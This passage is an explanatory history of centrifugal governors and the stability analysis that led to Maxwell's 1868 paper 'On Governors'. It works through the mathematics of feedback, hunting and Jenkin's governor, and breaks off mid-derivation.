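# Maxwell's analysis of governor instability and the birth of control theory

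## What a governor does and what it means for it to be stable

A centrifugal governor automatically keeps a machine running close to a chosen speed. On a steam engine, it lets in less steam when the engine runs fast and more when it runs slow. James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton fitted one to a steam engine around the end of 1788, and many other designs followed. Some made the speed swing up and down instead of holding it steady, a fault engineers called hunting. In 1868, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell published *On Governors*, which showed how to use a machine's equations to work out whether such swings die away or grow. Engineers now generally consider it the first important paper in control theory, the mathematical study of systems that correct themselves.

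### The parts, and one trip round the loop

Dionysius Lardner describes the usual arrangement in *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated* (1840). A cord or a train of gears from the flywheel's axle turns an upright spindle. Two heavy metal balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms and swing outwards and upwards as it turns faster. Short links connect the arms to a sleeve, which slides along the spindle as the balls spread. A forked lever rides in a groove in the sleeve, and rods connect the lever's far end to the throttle valve in the steam pipe.

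The height of the balls depends on the speed. For a weight swinging in a circle at the end of a light arm, the vertical distance from the pivot down to the weight is h = g/ω², where g is the acceleration of gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. The mass of the balls does not appear in the formula, though heavier balls push harder on the linkage. Lardner's governor normally ran at 36 revolutions a minute, which gives a distance of about 69 centimetres. At 39 revolutions, where the distance would be about 59 centimetres, the balls had flown out as far as their slots allowed, and at 34 they had dropped to the bottom of their travel. The governor therefore had a working range of only five revolutions a minute.

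In a typical factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the separate lathes, drills and looms, according to the University of Cambridge's notes on a Lego steam engine. If several operators slip their belts off at once, the steam pushes as hard as before against a smaller load, so the flywheel speeds up. The spindle speeds up with it, the balls swing out, the sleeve slides, and the lever partly closes the throttle valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder, and the engine stops gaining speed once the steam's push has fallen to match the new load. When the operators put their belts back, these movements happen in reverse.

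When the load is lightened, the engine settles at a slightly higher speed than before. The valve has to stay partly closed, so the balls must stay further out, and this requires the spindle to turn a little faster. Maxwell therefore classed Watt's device among what he called moderators, which reduce a change of speed but do not eliminate it. He kept the word governor for machines that restore the same speed whatever the load.

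### From millstones to steam engines

Watt took the idea for his governor from millwrights. In a flour mill the stones tend to move apart as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, and eighteenth-century millwrights built a device called a lift-tenter to press them back together. Otto Mayr (1970) traces the later development in *The Origins of Feedback Control*. In 1787 the English millwright Thomas Mead patented a windmill control that measured speed with whirling weights, known as a centrifugal pendulum. One set of weights worked the lift-tenter, and another reduced the area of the sails when the mill ran too fast.

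Boulton and Watt were then building the Albion Mill in London to show what Watt's new rotary engine could do. Boulton visited in May 1788, saw a lift-tenter there, presumably the work of John Rennie, the young engineer in charge of construction, and sent Watt an enthusiastic description. By November Watt and his colleagues had designed a version for the steam engine. They fitted the first one to the "Lap" engine at Boulton's works in Birmingham. According to the Science Museum Group's *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*, that engine drove 43 metal-polishing machines for 70 years.

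Watt did not patent the governor because he regarded it as an old device in a new place. Instead, the partners tried to keep it secret by asking their first customers to keep it out of public view. This did not work for long. In *A History of Automatic Control*, Bissell dates the first copy to 1793 and describes the governor spreading through England over the next ten years.

### Feedback, set point and gain

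The governor is a standard example of feedback. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, use the word for any arrangement in which two or more changing systems influence each other. The engine turns the governor, and the governor throttles the engine. Edmund Lee's earlier windmill control, patented in 1745, had sails that tilted out of the wind when the wind pushed too hard on them. Unlike Mead's mechanism, Lee's did not measure the speed of the mill, which it was meant to control. It responded to the force of the wind instead, so Mayr does not count it as feedback.

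The set point is the value a loop is meant to hold, here the normal speed of the engine. The error is the difference between the actual value and the set point. Feedback acts on the error whatever its cause, so the same linkage responds to a dropped belt, a hot boiler or a worn bearing. Karl Johan Åström, in *Governors and Stability Theory*, writes that feedback lets engineers build machines that resist disturbances and make good systems from poor components. He also lists two drawbacks. Feedback carries measurement errors into the machine, and it can make a machine unstable that would have run steadily without it.

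A loop's gain is how much correction it makes for a given error. In a Watt governor, the gain depends on the linkage between the arms and the valve, which determines how far the valve turns when the balls rise by an inch. Remco Leine built a toy version for students, which he describes in the University of Stuttgart's *The LEGO Watt Governor*. A sensor measures the height of the balls, and a small computer uses that reading to set the motor's power. The model runs steadily at one value of the gain, but changing only the gain can make the arms rise and fall without end in a limit cycle, an oscillation that settles at a fixed size.

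A correction can make matters worse because it takes time to act. The balls have mass and do not jump to their new height, and steam already past the valve goes on pushing the piston. By the time the valve has reached the right opening for a lighter load, the engine is running well above its normal speed, and the balls are still moving outwards, so they carry the valve too far. The engine now gets too little steam and slows to below the speed at which it should have settled. Lardner wrote in 1840 that the governor would "overdo it", then err the other way, and go on alternating until it settled. His remedy was to make the governor act so delicately on the throttle that even a considerable spread of the balls moved the valve only a little, which an engineer would now call low gain. But with a delicate linkage, the speed must change further before the valve reaches the opening that a new load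 requires, so the lasting error is larger.

### A correction rule in numbers

A rule much simpler than any engine shows the possible outcomes. Suppose a regulator acts once a second, each time removing a fraction k of the current error, where k is called the gain. If the error is x before a correction, it is (1 − k)x afterwards, and after n corrections it is (1 − k)ⁿ times its starting value. The table shows how the error changes for an engine that begins 10 revolutions a minute too fast.

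| k | Factor 1 − k | Error at the start and after each of four corrections | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 | smooth return |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25, 0.63 | shrinking oscillation |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 10, −11, 12.1, −13.3, 14.6 | growing oscillation |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 | steady growth |

With k = 1.5, each correction is 50% too large, so the engine overshoots the set point but ends up closer to it than before. With k = 2.1, it overshoots and ends up further away. A negative k means that the regulator pushes the wrong way, as a governor would if its lever gave a fast engine more steam. The error shrinks when the factor 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k is between 0 and 2. At exactly k = 2, the error alternates between 10 and −10 forever.

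Maxwell's paper lists four ways a disturbance may behave in a machine with a governor. It may continually increase, continually diminish, oscillate with growing amplitude, or oscillate with shrinking amplitude. Maxwell considered only the second and fourth acceptable in a good governor. Stability therefore means that the machine returns to its steady motion after a small disturbance.

The same rule can include a delay. If the regulator works from the previous second's reading, the new error is the present error minus k times the one before it. When k = 1, a single correction based on an up-to-date reading removes the whole error, but with the delayed reading, a sudden error of 10 runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and so on indefinitely. At k = 1.1 the swings grow. The one-step delay therefore lowers the upper limit for a safe gain from 2 to 1.

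### Continuous motion

In a real engine, the speed, the governor's balls and the valve all change continuously and at the same time, so the engineer uses differential equations instead of the once-a-second step rule. These equations relate each quantity to its own rate of change and to the other quantities. The exact equations for a governor are hard to solve because they contain squares and products of these quantities. For example, the centrifugal force on the balls grows with the square of the speed.

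Linearisation avoids this problem by considering only small departures from steady running. If the speed is V + v, where V is the normal speed and v is a small departure from it, its square is V² + 2Vv + v². For a normal speed of 36 and a departure of 0.5, the three terms are 1,296, 36 and 0.25, and leaving out the last one changes the total by about one part in 5,000. Treating the rest of the equations the same way makes every term a constant times a small departure or one of its rates of change. The results hold only near steady running, so linear equations can show that a swing starts to grow, but not its final size. In Maxwell's account, the swing grows until it reaches the governor's limit of action.

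Take one linear equation as an example. Let x be the distance of the balls from their steady position, and suppose that

d²x/dt² + 0.2 dx/dt + 1.01x = 0.

The first term is the acceleration of the balls. The second is viscous damping, a resistance proportional to the speed of movement, such as a piston in oil provides. The third is the pull back towards the steady position. To solve the equation, try a motion of the form e^(λt), where e is the constant 2.718… and λ is an unknown number. Taking the rate of change of this expression multiplies it by λ, so the differential equation turns into ordinary algebra:

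λ² + 0.2λ + 1.01 = 0.

This is the characteristic equation. Its roots are −0.1 + i and −0.1 − i, where i is the square root of −1.

A root with an imaginary part, a + bi, comes paired with a − bi, and together they give an oscillation of the form e^(at) cos(bt), apart from its starting size and phase. Here b sets how fast the motion oscillates, and a sets how fast it grows or decays. In the example the motion is e^(−0.1t) cos t. If time is in seconds, each full swing takes about 6.3 seconds and is a little over half the size of the one before. If the damping were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the roots would be 0.1 ± i, and each swing would be nearly twice the size of the one before.

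A delayed correction can make the damping negative. If the pull on the balls depends on where they were a short time τ ago, it depends on roughly x − τ dx/dt instead of x. Substituting this for x in the third term changes the damping from 0.2 to 0.2 − 1.01τ. Once the delay is longer than about a fifth of a second, the damping is negative and the swings grow.

A machine with more moving parts has a characteristic equation with higher powers of λ and so more roots. Its disturbance is a sum of motions, one for each real root and one for each pair. If even one motion has a positive a, it eventually becomes much larger than the others, so the machine is stable if and only if a is negative for every root. Where b is zero, the disturbance grows or shrinks without oscillating, which completes Maxwell's four kinds. Åström counts reducing a question about machinery to one about the roots of an equation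 among the main contributions of the 1868 paper. A designer can then determine whether a governor is stable without solving for its motion, provided there is some way to find the sign of a for each root.

For systems that move in steps, the trial solution is zⁿ, where n is the number of steps, and stability requires every root z to have a size below 1. (The size of a complex number u + vi is √(u² + v²).) The simple correction rule has only the root 1 − k, which again gives the range from 0 to 2. For the rule with the late reading, the characteristic equation is z² − z + k = 0. When k is above a quarter, its roots are a complex pair of size √k, which is why the swings neither grow nor shrink at k = 1. This stability condition is equivalent to the one for continuous motion, because a continuous motion with root a + bi, observed every T seconds, changes in size by the factor e^(aT) between observations,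 and that factor is below 1 exactly when a is negative.

The two cases still respond differently to a higher gain. A continuous loop with a single quantity and no delay obeys dx/dt = −cx. Its only root is −c, so a larger c only makes the error shrink faster. If a regulator imitates that loop in steps of T seconds, measuring the error at the start of each step and holding its correction fixed until the next, then k = cT, and the loop becomes unstable once cT exceeds 2. A smaller gain or a shorter step can restore stability.

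## Hunting before there was a theory: mill engines and Airy's telescope

Engineers lived with the faults of Watt's governor for decades before anyone could calculate them. Bissell lists three complaints that emerged as the device spread in the early nineteenth century: it left a lasting error in the speed, it responded slowly to a change of load, and it could hunt. Astronomers had similar trouble with the clockwork that turned their telescopes. In 1840 one of them, George Biddell Airy, tackled it with differential equations, 28 years before Maxwell's paper.

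### Lasting error and slow response

The lasting error could be large. In Lardner's example, the speeds at the two ends of the governor's travel differ by about 14% of the normal speed. According to *A Treatise on Working the Steam Engine*, an old engineers' manual, ordinary governors reduced variations in speed but were "thoroughly incompetent" to keep it uniform without a supplementary governor.

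The slow response comes partly from a lack of force. *All About Engines*, a later popular book, describes Watt's governor as not very powerful and slow to react. The balls have to move the valve themselves, and a small change of speed gives them little extra force to do it. In a governor with two 5-kilogram balls and arms and links of equal length, a 1% rise in speed increases the upward force on the sleeve by only about the weight of a 100-gram object. If friction in the linkage and valve can resist the weight of 500 grams, the speed must rise by about 5% before the sleeve moves. At a normal speed of 36 revolutions a minute, the engine could then drift between about 34.2 and 37.8 without any correction.

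### One cycle of hunting

Hunting can occur even in a governor with no friction. When the load drops, the balls are below the height that would give the valve the right opening for the new load, and the engine speeds up. If the governor hunts, the engine then repeats the following four moments.

| Balls | Valve and steam | Flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point, about to rise | Valve too far open, largest surplus of steam | Gaining speed most quickly |
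| Passing the right height on the way out | Steam matches the load | At its fastest |
| Highest point, about to fall | Valve too far closed, largest shortage of steam | Losing speed most quickly |
| Passing the right height on the way in | Steam matches the load | At its slowest |

Because of the flywheel, the engine is running too fast or too slow when the valve passes through its correct setting. The flywheel gains speed for as long as there is surplus steam, so the speed peaks only when the surplus has gone. By then the balls are moving outwards, and the high speed drives them further out. Half a cycle later, the engine is at its slowest while the balls are moving inwards, and gravity pulls them further in.

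The engine therefore pushes the balls in the direction they are already moving, and each push adds energy to the oscillation. The oscillation grows unless something removes energy faster, such as resistance in the governor's joints or a load that becomes harder to drive as the speed rises. A heavier flywheel helps because the same surplus of steam then changes the speed less.

### Whether better machining made hunting worse

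A common explanation for hunting is that friction steadied the rough early governors, and that better machining removed this protection. The idea has some support in physics. Åström lists rules that the Russian engineer Ivan Vyshnegradskii derived in the 1870s, one of which is that less friction in the governor harms stability. But the friction in those equations is viscous damping, which drains energy from a swing and disappears when the balls come to rest, so it does not stop them from reaching the correct height.

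Joints and sleeves also have dry friction, which Bissell blames for hunting. Dry friction takes energy out of a swing too, but it can hold the valve at a slightly wrong opening while the engine slowly gains or loses speed. Once the speed has changed enough to free the balls, they may jump past the right position and stick on the other side. The engine then drifts the opposite way until they break free again, which can produce a limit cycle.

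Smoother joints could have cured one kind of hunting and encouraged another. The dates do not fit the idea that better machining created the problem. Bennett, in *A Brief History of Automatic Control* (1996), places the first reports of hunting in the early years of the nineteenth century, and in 1840 Lardner described the governor's alternating errors as a familiar fault. Better machining may still have made hunting worse later, but showing this would require friction measurements from older and newer governors and records of how each behaved. Åström also lists heavier balls, lighter flywheels and a demand for smaller speed errors as harmful changes, any of which could have produced the same trend.

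### How common it was

Bennett's reports establish that hunting occurred, but not what share of engines suffered from it. Accounts of the period often include a figure of 75,000 governors in Britain by 1868, which has no clear origin. Even an accurate count would not show how many of the governors hunted. Åström's lecture slides give the figure for 1868 without a country or a source. The University of Illinois' *Feedback Control*, another set of lecture slides, gives "more than 75,000" and places the governors in England, also without a source.

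The patents are better evidence of what bothered customers. Inventors around the world obtained thousands of governor patents in the first 70 years of the century, and Bennett writes that many were for mechanisms meant to remove the lasting error. This suggests that hunting was not the only fault worth paying to fix, and perhaps not the main one. Trying to remove the lasting error also risked making hunting worse, because the most direct way to do so weakens stability.

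### What the inventors changed

Integral action is a correction that keeps accumulating as long as any error remains. Åström traces it to Périer in about 1790. The best-known version before 1868 was the chronometric governor of the brothers Werner and William Siemens, which William patented in 1846 and developed further in an 1853 patent.

The Siemens governor compared the engine's speed with the nearly constant speed of a revolving pendulum. Both drove a differential gear, whose third part turned at the difference between their speeds and moved the valve. If the engine ran faster than the pendulum, the gear kept closing the valve until the two speeds agreed. The valve could therefore come to rest at any opening while the engine ran at its normal speed. Bennett calls this a floating controller. The gear also provided what Bissell calls mechanical amplification, since the engine rather than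 the pendulum supplied the force to move the valve.

A simple calculation shows the price. Suppose that each 1% of surplus steam makes an engine gain one revolution a minute every second, and that the gear closes the valve by 1% a second for each revolution a minute of excess speed. Let w be the excess speed and v the surplus of steam. Then

dw/dt = v and dv/dt = −w, which together give d²w/dt² = −w.

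The characteristic equation is λ² + 1 = 0, and its roots, i and −i, have zero real part. If the load suddenly falls by 10%, the speed swings between 10 revolutions a minute too fast and 10 too slow, once every 6.3 seconds, and never settles. A gear that moved the valve four times as quickly would halve the size of the swings, but they would still not die away. Any delay in the steam would make them grow. A real engine needs some source of damping to settle, such as a load whose resistance rises with speed. Bissell notes that governors designed to leave no lasting error often had stability problems.

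Another approach was to respond to how quickly the speed was changing. Åström calls this derivative or inertial action, and his examples include an 1840 device listed under Hick's name. The Science Museum Group dates Hick's chronometric governor to the same year. In such a governor, a heavy part lags behind when the shaft speeds up, and the lag helps to move the valve. The correction then starts while the engine is still gaining speed, before the error has become large. In the hunting cycle, the valve closes earlier, which works against the mistimed push on the balls.

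The American engineer Charles Porter left the basic loop alone and made the governor stronger. His design of 1858 added a heavy weight that slid on the spindle and held the balls down. For equal arms and links, the height formula becomes

h = (1 + M/m) g/ω²,

where M is the mass of the central weight and m the mass of one ball. With 5-kilogram balls and a 40-kilogram weight, the governor must turn three times as fast to hold the balls at the same height, so 36 revolutions a minute becomes 108. A 1% rise in speed now lifts the sleeve with nine times as much force. The linkage that needed a 5% change of speed to overcome its friction would begin to move after a change of a little over half a percent.

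Porter's weight therefore dealt with slow response and with hunting caused by sticking. It did not remove the lasting error, which stayed the same percentage for the same travel of the balls. The weight also had to move with the balls, and its inertia could carry the valve too far.

Thomas Pickering's governor of 1862 replaced Porter's weight with springs. *All About Engines* describes balls mounted on flat steel springs, which resist bending. The springs provide a strong inward pull without a large mass to set in motion. Bennett adds that spring-loaded governors were smaller than Watt's or Porter's and could run faster than Watt's. Each valve opening still corresponded to a particular speed, so these governors too normally left a lasting error.

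None of these changes deliberately added viscous damping to the balls, although a piston in oil or a vane in water would have supplied it. The clearest early uses of liquid were in scientific instruments, where steady speed mattered more than in a mill and the machinery was much lighter.

### Poncelet's equations and Airy's telescope

According to Bennett, the French engineer Jean-Victor Poncelet showed in papers of 1826 and 1836 how differential equations could describe the governor's motion, but ran into difficulty when he tried to find the conditions for stability. Balancing the forces on the balls is enough to describe a governor at rest, but the equations needed to find out whether it hunts must also include the engine's changing speed, and the motions of the governor and the engine affect each other.

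Airy came to the problem through astronomy. A telescope must turn once in about 23 hours and 56 minutes to keep a star in view as the Earth rotates. If its drive runs 1% fast, the star drifts by about 9 arcseconds in a minute, several times the width of a sharp star image. An ordinary clock moves in ticks, which would jerk the telescope, so instrument makers used a weight to turn the gears and a revolving pendulum to limit their speed. In the simple version Maxwell describes, the pendulum revolves inside a circular case. If it turns too fast, its ball presses harder against the case, and friction slows it.

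Airy's *Account of the Northumberland Equatoreal and Dome* (1844) describes a more elaborate example, which he designed for the Cambridge Observatory. A 688-pound weight sank 3 feet 5 inches an hour, supplying a little less than one watt. It turned a spindle with two centrifugal balls about once a second. As the balls spread, they raised a slider and a train of levers, until the last lever pressed against the underside of a smooth wheel on the same spindle. The friction then prevented any further rise in speed. The observer could change the speed at which contact began (in modern terms, the set point) by moving a wedge under one lever's pivot.

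Airy called the movement of the finished Cambridge drive "extremely uniform", so it was not the regulator of this kind that, in the usual account, ran wild and drew him into the mathematics. James Challis, Airy's successor at the observatory, did find a small lasting error in the drive's rate when the telescope was out of balance. Airy suspected that the friction came on too gradually as the lever met oil and dirt. He suggested moving a joint so that the lever would travel further for the same spread of the balls, which would have raised the gain.

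The same book shows that Airy understood how small pushes can build up a large swing. The observatory dome rolled on six loose cannonballs. Airy warned that gusts in time with its natural swing could throw it off the walls, but that a very small resistance would stop the swing from starting. A gale in January 1836 had already moved the dome about 7 feet. In a hunting regulator, such pushes come from the regulator's own corrections instead of the wind.

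Airy's 1840 paper, *On the Regulator of the Clock-work for Effecting Uniform Movement of Equatoreals*, treated the balls as a pendulum free to revolve and to swing in and out. For a rod of length a at an angle θ to the vertical, his equation was

(dθ/dt)² + C/sin²θ − (2g/a) cos θ = D.

The starting motion determines the constants C and D. The equation expresses conservation of energy. Its first term comes from the inward and outward movement of the ball, the second from its rotation about the vertical, and the third from its height. The second term grows as the ball moves inwards because the ball then revolves faster, like a skater who pulls in her arms.

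The sines and cosines make the equation nonlinear, and some later writers say that Airy failed to explain the instability because he could not solve the equation. Bissell disagrees and says that Airy clearly demonstrated the tendency of such a system to become unstable. Airy's own account supports Bissell on the main point. In *On the Vibration of a Free Pendulum* (1851), Airy recalled an earlier study of a pendulum whose path differed only slightly from a circle. He had kept only the first power of that difference, a method now called linearisation. The study appeared in the same volume of the Royal Astronomical Society's *Memoirs* as the 1840 regulator paper, and is very probably that paper.

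Applied to the equation above, the method works as follows. Let α be the steady angle, Ω the steady rate of rotation and x a small departure from α. Differentiating the equation and leaving out squares and higher powers of x gives

d²x/dt² = −Ω²(4 − 3 sin²α) x.

The ball therefore swings in and out √(4 − 3 sin²α) times in each revolution, which is the ratio Airy stated in 1851. When α is 30 degrees, a ball that revolves once a second swings in and out about 1.8 times a second. The roots of the characteristic equation have no real part, so the swing neither grows nor dies away. Small pushes at the right moments easily set such a pendulum swinging.

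The brake can supply those pushes. When the ball is too far out, the brake slows the spindle, and when it is too far in, the driving weight speeds the spindle up again. Let w be the small departure of the speed that results from this braking. Without any damping, the equations have the form

d²x/dt² = −px + qw and dw/dt = −rx,

where p, q and r are positive constants, and r measures the strength of the brake. Together they give the characteristic equation λ³ + pλ + qr = 0. Because it has no λ² term, its three roots must add up to zero. One is real and negative, so the other two form a pair with a positive real part, and the swings grow however weak the brake is. With p = 1 and qr = 0.1, each swing is over a third larger than the one before. Resistance to the movement of the balls adds the missing λ² term, and friction in the joints and oil presumably did this in the Cambridge drive.

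The wording here is modern, but the conclusion is close to Airy's. *The Early Development of Control Theory*, a detailed study of his papers, finds that he used a disguised form of linearisation. It then analyses his regulator with twentieth-century methods and confirms his finding that the centrifugal pendulum's tendency to resonate makes the whole loop less stable. Nonlinearity did limit Airy in his 1851 note, where he could describe the motion only by an infinite series when the pendulum's path was a long, narrow oval. But he did not need an exact solution for large swings to find out whether small ones would grow.

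In 1851 Airy published a supplement to the regulator paper that stated conditions for stable operation, but Bennett finds it so terse that no one can tell how Airy obtained them. An engineer with a different governor would have had no way to adapt them.

Airy's later instruments used the Siemens brothers' approach. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Sidereal drive* describes the water-powered clock, controlled by a Siemens chronometric governor, that turned Greenwich's great equatorial telescope. In Maxwell's description of the Greenwich governors, a differential gear kept the force on a long, nearly vertical pendulum almost constant, so the pendulum's angle hardly changed. A fan attached to the pendulum acted as its brake, dipping into a liquid to a depth that depended on this angle. The gear also worked a separate brake on the main shaft, and a flywheel smoothed the shaft's motion.

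## Maxwell's 1868 analysis of Jenkin's governor

Maxwell sent *On Governors* to the Royal Society of London in February 1868, and the Society heard it on 5 March. The paper is 14 pages long and has no diagrams. Its fullest analysis is of a laboratory governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments.

### Why Maxwell took up the subject

In the early 1860s, telegraph engineers had no agreed unit of electrical resistance. From 1861, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science worked to establish one, with Jenkin as its secretary. According to William Thomson's *Note on the Contributions of Fleeming Jenkin*, Maxwell and Jenkin did most of the experimental work that led to the unit now called the ohm.

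They spun a coil of wire about a vertical axis. The Earth's magnetism produced a current in the moving coil, and the current deflected a small magnet hanging at its centre. A stronger magnetic field would have increased both the current and the force pulling the magnet back towards north, so the strength of the field cancels out. To a good approximation, the resistance depends only on the dimensions of the coil, the angle of the magnet and the speed of rotation. A 1% error in the speed therefore gives an error of about 1% in the resistance. Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* describes the governor as necessary for controlling the coil, and credits Jenkin and Maxwell with the first of these spinning-coil experiments.

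The common story is instead that hunting had become a serious problem for British industry and Maxwell set out to solve it. Some versions add that the research began at Cambridge, but Maxwell had no post there in 1868. He had left King's College London in 1865 to write his treatise on electricity and enlarge his house in Scotland, and became a professor at Cambridge only in 1871, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *James Clerk Maxwell* (2008).

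The evidence for a laboratory origin is stronger. Maxwell wrote to Thomson about the equations of governors in September 1863, more than four years before the paper. In the paper, he reports only one case of instability from practice, in Jenkin's governor, and gives Watt's governor a single sentence. Åström cites Bennett's judgement that Maxwell was concerned with special governors for instruments, not the typical engine governor.

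Maxwell cites Siemens's *On Uniform Rotation* (1866), which traces the swings of engines with Watt's governor to friction in the valve and linkage, so he knew about hunting in steam engines. He addressed his paper to engineers as well as mathematicians, and hoped the mathematics would point to a remedy. He evidently expected the theory to be useful in industry, but there is little sign that industry prompted it.

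Bittanti (2015), in *James Clerk Maxwell, a precursor of system identification and control science*, traces Maxwell's work on stability back to his prize essay on the rings of Saturn, which he worked on between 1855 and 1859. Since the rings had lasted for ages, Maxwell rejected any theory of their composition under which a small disturbance would destroy them. He found that a uniform solid ring would be unstable. A solid ring could be stable only if it carried, at one point, a mass between 4.43 and 4.87 times that of the rest, and astronomers would have seen such an uneven ring. He concluded that the rings consist of many separate bodies. He later applied the same stability test to machines in *On Governors*.

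### Why a moderator leaves an error and a governor does not

Maxwell took the distinction between moderators and governors from Siemens, who had objected that Watt's device could only moderate an engine's changes of speed. Maxwell expressed it in equations. Let x be the angle through which the main shaft has turned, so that dx/dt is its speed, and let V be the normal speed. P is the driving torque, or turning force, and R is the resisting torque. M is the moment of inertia of the machine, which measures how hard it is to change the speed of rotation, as mass does for motion in a straight line. A moderator adds a resistance of F for each unit of speed above V:

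M d²x/dt² = P − R − F(dx/dt − V).

Once the speed has settled, the left side is zero and the speed is V + (P − R)/F. If the driving torque exceeds the resistance by 10 units and F is 5, the machine runs 2 units too fast for as long as the surplus lasts. Raising F to 50 cuts the error to 0.2, but no finite F removes it.

For a governor, the force F(dx/dt − V) also has to move a separate piece of the mechanism. Let y be the distance or angle this piece has moved, B its inertia, and G the extra resistance it puts on the machine for each unit of movement. Then

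B d²y/dt² = F(dx/dt − V) and M d²x/dt² = P − R − F(dx/dt − V) − Gy.

The governor has integral action. The piece can stay at rest only if no force acts on it, which requires the speed to be exactly V. But it can rest at any value of y, so the resistance Gy can balance any surplus driving torque within the machine's range.

Integrating the first of these equations over time gives B dy/dt = F(x − Vt), so x equals Vt whenever the separate piece comes to rest. The shaft has then turned exactly as far as it would have without any disturbance. A clock driven by such a machine would return to the right time, as well as the right rate, after running fast.

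The roots of the characteristic equation determine which of Maxwell's four kinds of disturbance occur, and therefore whether the separate piece comes to rest. In his day, real roots were called "possible" and complex roots "impossible". Maxwell observed that inventors did not generally notice the motions that correspond to the impossible roots. They thought about how the machine was designed to act, which the real root usually describes.

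### Jenkin's governor part by part

In Jenkin's governor, a pair of balls turns with the main shaft inside a ring. Maxwell calls the ring a loose wheel because it can turn separately about the same axis. Springs hold the balls in at low speeds. Above a certain speed, V₁, the balls press outwards on the ring, and friction tends to drag the ring round with the shaft. As the ring turns, it tightens a brake on the main shaft through a worm gear.

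Friction can push the ring in only one direction, so a hanging weight pulls it the other way to release the brake. At the normal speed, the friction balances the weight and the ring stays where it is. Above that speed the friction is stronger and the brake tightens, and below it the weight is stronger and the brake loosens. Jenkin's weight hangs in a viscous liquid, which resists the ring's movement but does not affect where it can rest.

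The friction depends on the square of the speed, so Maxwell linearised it. Suppose each ball has mass m and turns at a distance r from the axis, and let μ be the coefficient of friction between the ball and the ring. The two balls together produce a torque of 2μmr²[(dx/dt)² − V₁²]. For speeds close to V₁, this is approximately F(dx/dt − V₁), where F = 4μmr²V₁. The following list defines all the symbols.

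| Letter | Meaning in Jenkin's governor |
|---|---|
| x, y | Angles turned by the main shaft and by the ring |
| M, B | Moments of inertia of the whole machine and of the ring with its attachments |
| P, R | Driving torque and resisting torque on the main shaft |
| V₁, V | Speed at which the balls begin to press on the ring, and normal speed |
| F | Friction torque for each unit of speed above V₁ |
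| G | Braking torque for each unit of angle turned by the ring |
| Y | Viscous resistance for each unit of the ring's speed |
| W | Constant torque of the hanging weight |

The equation for the ring is

B d²y/dt² = F(dx/dt − V₁) − Y dy/dt − W,

and the equation for the machine is

M d²x/dt² = P − R − F(dx/dt − V₁) − Gy.

F appears in both because the balls drag the ring forwards and the ring drags the balls back. So besides working the brake, the rubbing acts as a small moderator on the shaft.

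When the ring is at rest, the first equation gives the normal speed, V = V₁ + W/F. This speed does not depend on the driving torque, so a change of power alters the position of the brake but not the final speed. Maxwell considered the design's main disadvantage to be that the speed depends on friction, through F, since the rubbing surfaces cannot always stay in the same condition. If W/F is 5% of the normal speed, a film of oil that reduces the friction by a tenth raises the normal speed by about 0.6%. The advantage is that the balls stay at the same distance from the axis, so their pressure on the ring always depends on the speed in the same way.

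The liquid also keeps the shaft from making up every extra or missing turn. With Y included, the shaft settles at x = Vt + (Y/F)y, so it returns to its normal speed, but with a discrepancy in its turns that grows with the liquid's viscosity.

Maxwell explained how to measure the two constants that describe the governor's strength. To find F, the experimenter disconnects the brake, fixes the ring in place and runs the machine with two different driving torques, P and P′. If the speeds are V and V′, then F = (P − P′)/(V − V′). To find G, the experimenter lets the governor work normally and notes the two positions of the brake, y and y′. Then G = (P − P′)/(y − y′).

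### The cubic equation and its stability condition

Let w be a small departure of the shaft's speed from V, and u a small departure of the ring from its resting position. The constant terms cancel, leaving

M dw/dt = −Fw − Gu and B d²u/dt² = Fw − Y du/dt.

Now suppose that both departures vary as e^(nt), where n is Maxwell's letter for the unknown root. The equations become (Mn + F)w = −Gu and (Bn² + Yn)u = Fw. Multiplying them together and cancelling wu gives (Mn + F)(Bn² + Yn) = −FG, or

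MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0.

This is the characteristic equation of Jenkin's governor. Maxwell stated that the motion is stable if

(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B,

but did not show how he reached the result. A short proof is possible with school algebra.

Divide the cubic by MB and write it as n³ + a₁n² + a₂n + a₃ = 0, where a₁ = F/M + Y/B, a₂ = FY/(MB) and a₃ = FG/(MB). All three coefficients are positive. The left side is therefore positive when n is zero or any positive number, and it is negative when n is a large enough negative number. Somewhere between, it must pass through zero, so there is at least one negative real root. Call it −α. The cubic then factors as

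(n + α)(n² + βn + γ).

Multiplying this out and comparing coefficients gives a₁ = α + β, a₂ = αβ + γ and a₃ = αγ. Since a₃ and α are positive, so is γ. The roots of the quadratic factor have sum −β and product γ. If they are a complex pair, each has real part −β/2. If they are real, they have the same sign because their product is positive, so both have the sign of their sum, −β. In both cases the machine is stable exactly when β is positive.

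The sign of β follows from the coefficients:

a₁a₂ − a₃ = (α + β)(αβ + γ) − αγ = β(α² + αβ + γ) = β(α² + a₂).

The last bracket is positive, so β is positive exactly when a₁a₂ is greater than a₃. Putting back the original letters and multiplying both sides by M/F gives Maxwell's condition, which can be applied without solving the cubic.

Multiplying the condition by B makes it easier to interpret:

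FY/M + Y²/B > G.

If Y is zero, the left side is zero and no governor of this kind can be stable, however weak its brake, so the viscous liquid is essential. Without it, the accumulated error sets the ring's speed instead of its position, and the ring is still moving when the error reaches zero. With enough liquid resistance, the ring moves at a rate roughly proportional to the error and stops soon after the error disappears.

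A heavier ring makes stability harder to achieve, because B divides one of the terms on the left. If the ring had no inertia, the governor would be stable for any G. A heavier machine also makes stability harder to achieve, whereas a heavier flywheel makes it easier for an engine with Watt's governor. The rubbing of the balls steadies the shaft directly, but it has less effect when the shaft has more inertia. With B = F = 1, Y = 1.7 and G = 4, the left side is 4.59 for M = 1, and the governor is stable. For M = 2 it is 3.74, and the governor hunts.

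### From faster regulation to a dancing motion

Take a governor with M = B = F = 1 and G = 4, with time in seconds and the other quantities in matching units. Its characteristic equation is

n³ + (Y + 1)n² + Yn + 4 = 0,

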